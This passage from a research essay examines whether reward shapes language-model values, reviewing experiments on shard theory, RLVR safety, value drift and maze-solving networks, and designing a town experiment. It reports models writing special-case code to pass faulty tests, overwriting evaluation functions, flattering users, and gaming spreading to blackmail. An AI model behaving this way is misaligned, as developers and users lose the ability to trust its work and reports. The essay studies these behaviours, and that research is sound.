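Better tests would remove the reward for cheating, but they might not remove every tendency towards it. The forum post *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers gave the model coding problems that each included one incorrect test case, and urged it in a prompt to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the incorrect one. The model wrote such code 28 per cent of the time.

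The team sampled ten attempts at each problem, kept only honest solutions, and checked them with another model and by hand. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples, after removing the encouragement to cheat from the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more than the original. A copy trained on honest solutions without changing the prompt cheated less.

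The written reasoning in the examples probably explains much of this. Half of the reasoning mentioned the test cases, and about a third included an intention to pass them. Because the prompt no longer contained the encouragement, the model learned to think about passing tests without being told to. When the researchers trained other models on the same examples, GPT-4o also cheated more than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot, cheated less, but still more than when they were trained without the change of prompt.

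Some of the effect could come from the choice of problems. One reader pointed out that discarding every cheating solution might leave mainly problems on which cheating was difficult. The ten attempts at each problem reduce this concern, because even a model that cheated on a problem 90 per cent of the time would produce at least one honest solution about 65 per cent of the time.

Turner, who had suggested the line of research, called the result a win for the view that reward reinforces the computations that precede it. In his reading, training favoured only honest choices but also strengthened the habit of considering dishonest ones. He admitted that his prediction was loose. He had wondered whether perfect feedback could still produce cheating, but had not predicted that suspicious reasoning would cause it.

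Another reader separated two claims that Turner's interpretation combines. The first is that the reasoning a model writes affects how it generalises, and the second is that the internal reason it wrote that text also does. Training favours whatever change most easily makes the text more likely, and that change may not strengthen the computation that originally produced the text. The experiment supports the first claim, but shard theory depends on the second, which is harder to test.

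The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward. Keeping the good attempts and training on them resembles reinforcement learning, but RLVR normally uses the same prompt to generate a rollout and to train on it. The researchers say their procedure is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Several readers proposed training on the answers without the reasoning, which would be a useful control.

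*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reverses the procedure. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on those answers as if the prompt had permitted it. This kept models from learning to write special code for incorrect tests, overwrite evaluation functions or flatter users, even though the developers never corrected the faulty training signal. According to the forum version, *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming*, switching the two prompts strongly encourages misbehaviour.

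Like the findings on inoculation prompting, these results show that a list of rewards is not enough to predict what a model will learn. Anyone testing whether developers can shape values through the reward schedule would also have to record the prompts.

### Safety before and after ordinary RLVR

When rewards for maths and code are mostly sound, safety appears to change much less. Cho and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after RLVR on five sets of prompts, most of which asked for harmful content. One automatic judge scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and another classified each answer as harmful or not.

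Across the models trained with RLVR, the average harmfulness score changed by −0.019, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.040 to 0.006. The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. In two models that learned reasoning through supervised fine-tuning, the score rose by 0.83 and the share of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points.

These averages conceal some variation. The table shows the share of harmful answers on the largest set, which had 1,000 prompts.

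| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths, with GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths, with another algorithm | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
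| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Much of the overall decrease comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was by far the most harmful model before RLVR. The largest model's rise from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent is bigger than sampling error would explain, although its results on the other four sets changed by at most 2.5 points. RLVR therefore changed how harmful some of these models were, but it did not reliably make them more harmful.

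The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less clear, because the supervised models learned from different data. The researchers' own RLVR runs used grade-school maths and stopped early, so they were much milder than training at a leading laboratory.

This null result does not count against shard theory. Grade-school maths problems seldom require a decision about whether to help someone do harm, so the theory gives little reason to expect that rewarding a model for solving them would change how it makes that decision. Refusing harmful requests is also only one part of what people mean by values. Cho and colleagues did not test whether the models kept their promises or told the truth when it put them at a disadvantage, and few studies seem to have compared such moral choices before and after RLVR on maths or code.

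### Where expressed values change

Studies that measure values more directly have mostly examined other kinds of training. In the *Value Drifts* experiments, supervised fine-tuning set most of the models' stances, and the direction of the changes depended on the training examples. The Llama model that became much more neutral about immigration was trained on real conversations between users and an earlier chatbot. That chatbot tended to give neutral answers, which the model apparently imitated. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base model on artificially generated tasks instead, neutrality rose by only 1 percentage point and support for immigration rose by 15.

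It isn't always obvious which examples will affect which values. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that supervised training on helpful answers lowered scores on an English test of moral reasoning by 25.5 percentage points, while training on code raised them. This gain didn't carry over to tests in other languages, partly because the models didn't always reply in the language of the question. A higher score may therefore reflect better reasoning in English more than a change in what the model cares about.

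*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models balance honesty and kindness. In its scenarios, someone has made a cake or written a poem, and the speaker has to comment on it. Their true opinion of it may be as low as one star out of five. The researchers used a psychological model of polite speech to estimate how much weight each language model gave to conveying the truth, sparing the other person's feelings and appearing to care about both. Models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to the truth than to feelings.

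The comparison can't show that rewards for correct answers caused this bluntness. For OpenAI and Google, the researchers compared different models, which may have differed in many parts of their training. For Anthropic, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a reasoning budget, so any difference there would come from the reasoning and not from extra rewards.

Murthy and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment on open models, testing all eight combinations of two starting models, two sets of feedback and two preference-training algorithms. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the algorithm. Here too, the imitation prior is a serious alternative to reward as the source of a model's values, although neither this experiment nor *Value Drifts* included an RLVR stage.

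### Why a deployed model's values are hard to attribute

Developers train deployed reasoning models on maths and code, but also on human preferences, on rubrics (written criteria that another model uses to grade answers) and sometimes on descriptions of the character they want the model to have. Some of these rewards resemble human social rewards. A reward model trained to predict approval may score a tactful answer highly, much as a friend might smile at it.

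Anyone comparing a child with a deployed model therefore cannot assume that the model was never rewarded for kindness. If it comforts a distressed user, the habit might come from human text, example conversations, preference training or a rubric about empathy. RLVR may have had no effect on the habit, or may have weakened it before a later stage restored it.

The stages can also interact. For example, RLVR on tasks that allow cheating may have a different effect on a model that already associates cheating with bad character. Crediting one stage with a fixed share of a model's honesty therefore makes little sense. Even a developer with saved copies from every stage would know only what each stage changed when the stages were run in that order.

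### How social rewards last in people

People receive social rewards long before they can solve equations. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) list praise, smiles, laughter, punishment and correction among the direct forms, and instruction and demonstration among the indirect ones. They argue that these influences help explain why cultures and individuals differ so much in what they find rewarding. For example, some people enjoy spicy food that others find painful, and some pursue money while others pursue knowledge or fame.

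The person who gives social rewards isn't always there. In a simple reinforcement learner, behaviour fades when its reward disappears, yet many people stay honest and generous when nobody is watching. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner simulated one possible explanation. Their learner moved around a small grid, and a simulated caregiver rewarded it for reaching a green square. Each step forward carried a small penalty.

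After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver left. An ordinary learner soon stopped going to the square, because moving still had a cost and arriving no longer brought a reward. Another learner had trained a second network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and used those predictions as an internal reward once the caregiver was gone. Its total reward was

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Here Rₑ is the reward or penalty from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the internal reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. This learner reached the square as often as one whose caregiver never left. It could also keep learning in grids with more obstacles than it had met while the caregiver was present.

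The method failed when the second network had been trained on too few rewards. With one-twelfth of the usual data, the learner earned more and more internal reward by moving in loops while reaching the square less often. In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the learner for helping another player reach a goal by moving a boulder out of the way, and the learner internalised this behaviour too.

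This account differs from the simplest version of shard theory, in which reward directly strengthens the thoughts that lead to sharing or helping. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's model, reward also teaches the learner what the caregiver would approve of, and this knowledge keeps strengthening the behaviour later. The simulation shows that this mechanism can work, but it doesn't show that people have it.

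A deployed reasoning model is poorly suited to testing which of the two accounts is right. Its weights are fixed, so a habit can't fade when the rewards stop, whether or not the model has internalised those rewards. The reward model used in preference training has a similar role to the simulated learner's second network, but it is a separate program and usually isn't used after release. To see whether a value lasts without outside approval, researchers would need to let the model keep learning after that approval stopped.

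### What maths and code rewards can test

Researchers can use rewards for maths and code to test whether reward strengthens the thinking that led to it, as long as that thinking plays a part in solving the tasks. They can measure whether persistence, overconfidence or a willingness to cut corners grows during training, then test for it in situations unrelated to maths or code. An unexpected spread, such as from gaming tests to blackmail, is informative, but it supports shard theory only if the theory's proponents can predict where the effect will appear. Otherwise the theory fits both the spread that Jose and Stastny found and the stability that Cho and colleagues mostly found.

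Code tasks with faulty tests are also useful for studying what a model pursues, because faulty tests make writing a working program and passing the tests different goals. Choosing the working program is some evidence that the model values the task itself. Gaming the tests would not show that it values reward, given Turner's distinction between specification gaming and reward optimization.

Claims about the reward schedule are only partly testable. Developers could vary how often cheating succeeds, or give partial credit for honestly admitting failure, and forecast how the change would affect the model's honesty. But they could not test whether a schedule produces loyalty or compassion by rewarding correct proofs, because those motives would seldom affect whether a proof succeeds.

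Training with these rewards can't test how people come to value friends or learn to avoid embarrassment. Shard theory would lead us to expect that a model trained on mathematics cares no more about people than it did before. A test of social values needs rewards that depend on how the learner treats others, and those others must respond to what the learner does.

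## Designing an experiment that closes the gaps

An experimenter can make each gap a variable in one study that tests whether the history of rewards, rather than the pretraining text, determines which values appear in which contexts.

The experiment could use a simulated town, described in text, with a workshop and a market. In both places the learner can help another character or check its own work, but it seldom has time for both. For half the learners, helping earns reward at the market and checking earns it in the workshop. For the other half, the rewards are swapped. After training, the experimenter puts each learner in an unfamiliar market and an unfamiliar workshop, where neither behaviour earns reward, and records which behaviour it gives up more to do.

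The experiment also needs to vary the pretraining text. One corpus describes people who help each other at markets and check their work in workshops, and the other swaps the two settings. Pairing each corpus with each of the two reward histories makes four groups. In two groups the text and the rewards favour the same values, so the result can't show which mattered. In the other two they conflict, and the learner's choices show which had more influence.

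A run counts as following its rewards if the learner prefers the rewarded behaviour in both places. A learner that chose at random in each place would meet this criterion in 25 per cent of runs.

### A setting for each gap

| Gap | Ordinary setting | Setting that closes the gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The imitation prior | A standard base model | A base model pretrained on a corpus written for the experiment | A weaker learner, and new pretraining for every base model |
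| Episodic fixed tasks | Assigned jobs, with a reset after each | A town that never resets, where the learner picks its activities | One long life, which computers can't divide among themselves |
| No learning after training | Weights frozen for the last part of the learner's life | Updates that never stop | Forgetting, and tests throughout the run |
| Rewards mostly for maths and code | A program scores finished jobs | Finished jobs, food and other characters' approval | Characters that the learner can't easily fool |

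An easier way to change the imitation prior is to remove only text about AI from an ordinary corpus. The corpus would still contain thousands of accounts of people helping each other, so this method suits a test of reward-seeking better than a test of this claim. An experimenter using a standard base model can still swap the rewards, but not the text.

The persistent town also requires a different learning algorithm. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, but a learner in a town that never resets meets each situation only once, so the experimenter would need the older methods that estimate expected reward with a second network. Each update should also use only a small amount of experience, because averaging over large batches would hide the effects of early luck.

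If the weights keep changing during a test, the test could teach the learner something. The experimenter can avoid this by saving a copy of the learner at regular intervals, testing the copy and then discarding it.

For the social rewards, other characters must remember how the learner treated them and respond accordingly. Simple scripted characters are easy to exploit, while characters that learn make each town develop differently. The total amount of reward should be equal in both settings, or the learner with more sources of reward would get more reinforcement.

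### Matching the rewards with a yoked copy

The study must also show that the link between behaviour and reward matters, not just the training. Coin-toss rewards break that link, but they also change how many rewards arrive and when. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) used a stricter control from research on animal learning. Two copies of a small Qwen model played a game in which they answered A or B twice. One copy earned rewards through its answers, while the other, "yoked" copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered.

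Both copies then learned a new task. The copies that had controlled their rewards improved faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.02 percentage points of expected reward. They had also practised different answers from the other copies, so Schulz ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards depended on its answers again learned faster, in all 16 pairs.

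Schulz measured learning speed rather than values, but the result matters for the town. If a learner's reward history changes how quickly it learns, one learner may show a value earlier than another without ending up holding it more strongly. Repeated tests during the run would help distinguish faster learning from a stronger value.

Yoking can also isolate the effect of choosing one's own activities if one learner chooses and its twin follows the same timetable. But Schulz describes earlier work by Ostrovski and colleagues in which a network trained on another learner's experience failed to learn the task. The experimenter should therefore check that the twins are about equally skilled before comparing their values.

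### Why the training run is the unit of replication

Asking one trained model 10,000 questions gives a precise picture of that model. It doesn't show whether a second run with the same rewards would produce the same values, because all the answers come from one set of weights, shaped by the chance events of one training run.

Statisticians use a standard formula to calculate how many independent answers a set of related answers is worth:

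effective number = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs, k is the number of questions per run, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between runs. Suppose an experimenter asks five models, each from a separate run, 1,000 questions each, and ρ is 0.5. The 5,000 answers give only about as much information as 10 independent ones. More questions would hardly help, because the effective number of independent answers can't exceed m/ρ, which is 10 in this case.

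Sometimes the experimental unit is larger than a single run. To compare two corpora, the experimenter needs several separately pretrained base models for each corpus, because all runs from one base model share its peculiarities. If several learners live in one town and affect each other, the whole town counts as one unit.

Schulz's first eight pairs all came from one starting checkpoint, so the effect could have been specific to it. Schulz therefore trained eight more checkpoints, ran three pairs from each and averaged the results within each checkpoint. The advantage fell to 3.02 points but was positive for all eight.

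### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose 30 per cent of runs follow their rewards in one arm (a group of runs with the same settings) and 50 per cent do in another. The usual approximation for the number of runs in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The rates are p₁ and p₂. The value 1.96 sets a two-sided threshold of 5 per cent, which limits false alarms to one study in twenty when there is no difference. The value 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists, at 80 per cent. For rates of 30 and 50 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 runs per arm.

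| Rates in the two arms | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 91 |
| 30% and 70% | 21 |
| 20% and 80% | 7 |

The approximation underestimates how many runs small groups need. With Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small samples, the last comparison needs 12 runs per arm.

Very small learners make that many runs practical. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a reinforcement learning study, reports 43 runs that took 12.8 hours on one Apple computer without a graphics processor, or about 18 minutes each. At that speed, two arms of 91 runs would take a little over two days. A language model that lives one long life in a persistent town would need far more time per run, plus time for pretraining. A feasible study must therefore look for large effects, and finding none wouldn't prove that there is no effect.

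Paired designs can need fewer runs when the effect is consistent. If every pair differs in the same direction, an exact test gives p = 2/2ⁿ for n pairs. Five pairs give 0.063, just above the 0.05 threshold, and six give 0.031.

### Which combinations to run

Four factors with two settings each give 16 combinations. A simpler plan uses five arms: a baseline with all the ordinary settings and four that each close one gap. The table shows what each design needs to detect a change from 30 to 50 per cent.

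| Design | Arms | Total runs | What it shows about interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline plus one change at a time | 5 | 455 | Nothing |
| Half of the combinations | 8 | 184 | Effects of pairs of factors, but each mixed with another pair's |
| All combinations | 16 | 192 | All of them, though only large ones reliably |

The 16-arm design needs fewer runs than the five-arm design because every run contributes to all four comparisons. With 12 runs per arm, 96 runs have a persistent town and 96 do not, and the other factors split the runs equally too. But each comparison averages over the settings of the other three factors. Comparing two particular arms with the same precision would still take about 90 runs per arm, or 1,456 across all 16 arms.

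An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. A persistent town might make little difference to a standard base model, whose habits are already strong, but a large difference to a learner with a weak imitation prior. The five-arm design would miss this interaction because it changes each factor separately. Detecting a 20-point difference between the two effects takes roughly 720 runs, about four times as many as detecting a 20-point average effect.

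The factors are likely to interact, because shard theory describes a process in which a mostly unformed mind, a continuous life and varied rewards work together. The 16-arm design is therefore better if there is enough compute to run it. If there isn't, the experimenter could vary only the imitation prior and whether the town persists, which takes four arms and still tests the interaction between those two factors.

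### What the maze experiments found

Researchers have studied reward-trained networks that had not been trained on text. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, each with 3.5 million weights, to guide a mouse through mazes, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During the main network's training, the cheese always lay in the top-right five-by-five squares of the maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner supervised, then examined mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and the mouse had to choose between it and the top-right corner.

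The mouse sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Predictions based on three distances matched its choice in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese near the corner, where cheese had earned reward in training. The straight-line distance to the cheese also affected its choice, even after accounting for the number of steps. The team had used shard theory to predict this effect. Only the number of steps would affect an agent that simply maximised reward.

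The team also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations) halfway through the network seemed to track the cheese. When the researchers replaced these activations with ones from a maze whose cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations could draw the mouse towards the matching part of the maze.

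The team's forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes such circuits as parts of a cheese shard. One reader objected that a channel might only record where the cheese is, which is closer to a belief than a desire. Turner replied that a motive has to consist of simple operations that don't look like motives individually. He may be right, but moving the recorded location would redirect the mouse whether the channel is part of a motive or only a belief about where the cheese is.

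The other networks provide a rough test of the reward schedule, because each had a cheese region of a different size. The two with the smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right area. In the other 13, the mouse was less likely to pursue cheese that was more steps away. The effect of straight-line distance was less consistent. It had the predicted sign in nine networks, disappeared in three and reversed in one. With only one network per region size, nobody can tell whether these differences came from the rewards or from chance.

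The results support the thesis that agents have several goals and pursue them in different contexts. But critics suspected that more varied training or a more capable learner would have produced a mouse that nearly always went for the cheese. The maze networks had no imitation prior, but they still faced resets, fixed tasks and a single kind of reward, so they close only one of the four gaps.

### Writing down the predictions first

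Team Shard, a research group that included Turner and Pope, carried out the maze project. The group had planned to publish shard theory's experimental predictions in advance, test how reward schedules shape the values of trained agents, and develop tools for finding values inside language models.

In one early case, OpenAI had trained an agent to craft a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. When someone gave it a full stack of diamonds at the start, it still began by punching trees and making basic tools. It seemed to value the steps as well as the result. But training had also rewarded the steps, and the agent was so unskilled that it may only have been confused.

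The town experiment could measure what an agent values by the detours it takes. Team Shard proposed this as a better measure for CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. The group reasoned that if an agent gives something up to go out of its way for something else, it must value what it goes after to some degree. It mostly expected the agent to value everything that had regularly accompanied reward, and said that an agent that valued only coins would come close to falsifying shard theory. The group then decided to move on to text adventures with language models, which it expected to be more informative.

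Before releasing the maze results, Turner posted a questionnaire, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, and promised to publish the findings whether or not they confirmed his hunches. He asked readers how likely it was that the network had a single objective, several goals activated by different contexts, or something stranger. He also asked what the team would conclude, and one respondent answered "conclude what you want" instead of giving a probability. Forecasts are more useful if they specify a measurement and a threshold.

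Advance predictions also show which results surprised the researchers. The team had expected the mouse to seek cheese less when its decision point was further from the corner, but the first analysis showed the opposite. Peli Grietzer later found that this effect was a statistical artefact.

Readers must also be able to check when the researchers made each forecast. *Satisfied, Not Solving* gives a digital fingerprint of each of its planning files, so readers can check that the published files match the fingerprints. But nobody deposited the files or fingerprints with an outside service at the time, so readers have to trust the stated dates. Depositing the town study's forecasts with a public registry before the first run would solve this problem.

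### Pretraining with reward

Some researchers want to replace ordinary pretraining with reward-based training for reasons unrelated to values. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* that predicting human text teaches models superficial patterns and limits what they can later discover through reinforcement learning.

Han and colleagues' main experiment used Go on a small nine-by-nine board. One agent learned from reward alone, and another only imitated games by the top 100 players. Others imitated those games and then continued with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from their imitated play. The reward-only agent beat the pure imitator every time. Against the agents that continued with reinforcement learning, it won 66 per cent of games when the penalty was mild and 92 per cent when it was stricter. Han and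 colleagues expect the difference to vanish with no penalty and unlimited training. An experimenter should therefore set this penalty to zero when testing whether rewards can override what a model learned from text.

Learning language this way is much harder. A language model chooses among roughly 40,000 tokens at each step, so a learner that starts by choosing at random has about one chance in 10²³ of producing a particular five-token phrase. With 20 symbols, the chance is one in 3.2 million. Han and colleagues propose starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols, then gradually enlarging the vocabulary until the learner can handle natural language. They acknowledge that skills from the artificial tasks might not transfer.

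*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) and *RLP* (2025) would not remove the imitation prior, because people's writing still determines what the model learns to predict. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* rewards a model for reasoning its way to the correct next token in existing text. *RLP* adds rewards for reasoning that helps the model predict ordinary text, including web pages.

### When the learner is too weak

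The main trade-off in this design is that removing the imitation prior may leave the learner too weak to form the values in question. A maze network that can pursue cheese, for example, has no way to represent a friend. Reward can't strengthen a decision to help another character if the learner can't tell that the character needs help.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show how much a model's learning from reward can depend on what it learned earlier. They pretrained a model from scratch on a very simple artificial grammar, then used GRPO to teach it to reduce long strings to a single symbol. The model learned to combine several steps into valid shortcuts, which let it solve problems at difficulty levels where the pretrained model had failed in 1,024 attempts. Whether shortcuts emerged depended on how pretraining had organised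 the basic steps. The main results are averages over only three runs, but the researchers knew the whole grammar and could therefore check every step the model took.

A reasonable compromise for the town is a corpus in simple language that describes people, tools and needs. The learner would still have an imitation prior, but the experimenter would know what it contained. Using corpora of three or four sizes would show whether reward has less influence as the learner reads more.

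If learners don't acquire the expected preferences even in the groups where text and rewards favour the same values, they are too weak for the test. A successful learner's preference for helping a character in a text-based town would still be a much simpler value than human friendship.

### Which results would count

| Result | How it bears on the claim |
|---|---|
| When text and rewards conflict, most learners follow their rewards in unfamiliar places, across several base models | For |
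| Capable learners follow the text instead | Against |
| Learners with opposite reward histories develop the same preferences | Against |
| Text and rewards both have a clear influence | Against the claim as stated, but not against a weaker one in which reward is one of several influences |
| Learners repeat the rewarded behaviour only in the places where they trained | Neither, because any account of habit predicts it |
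| Learners fail to acquire the preferences even when text and rewards agree | Neither, because they are too weak |
| The estimates are too imprecise to tell following the text from following the rewards | Neither |

The experimenter must set the boundaries between these results before training, including how similar an unfamiliar market must be to the old one and what share of runs counts as "most". Under the likelihood-ratio rule, a successful prediction from the reward record is stronger evidence if the text made the predicted pattern unlikely.

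The arms may also give different results. Suppose learners follow their rewards after pretraining on the small corpus but follow the text when they start from a standard base model. Shard theory could then be right about learners that begin with few habits, which may include infants, but still predict the values of reasoning models poorly.
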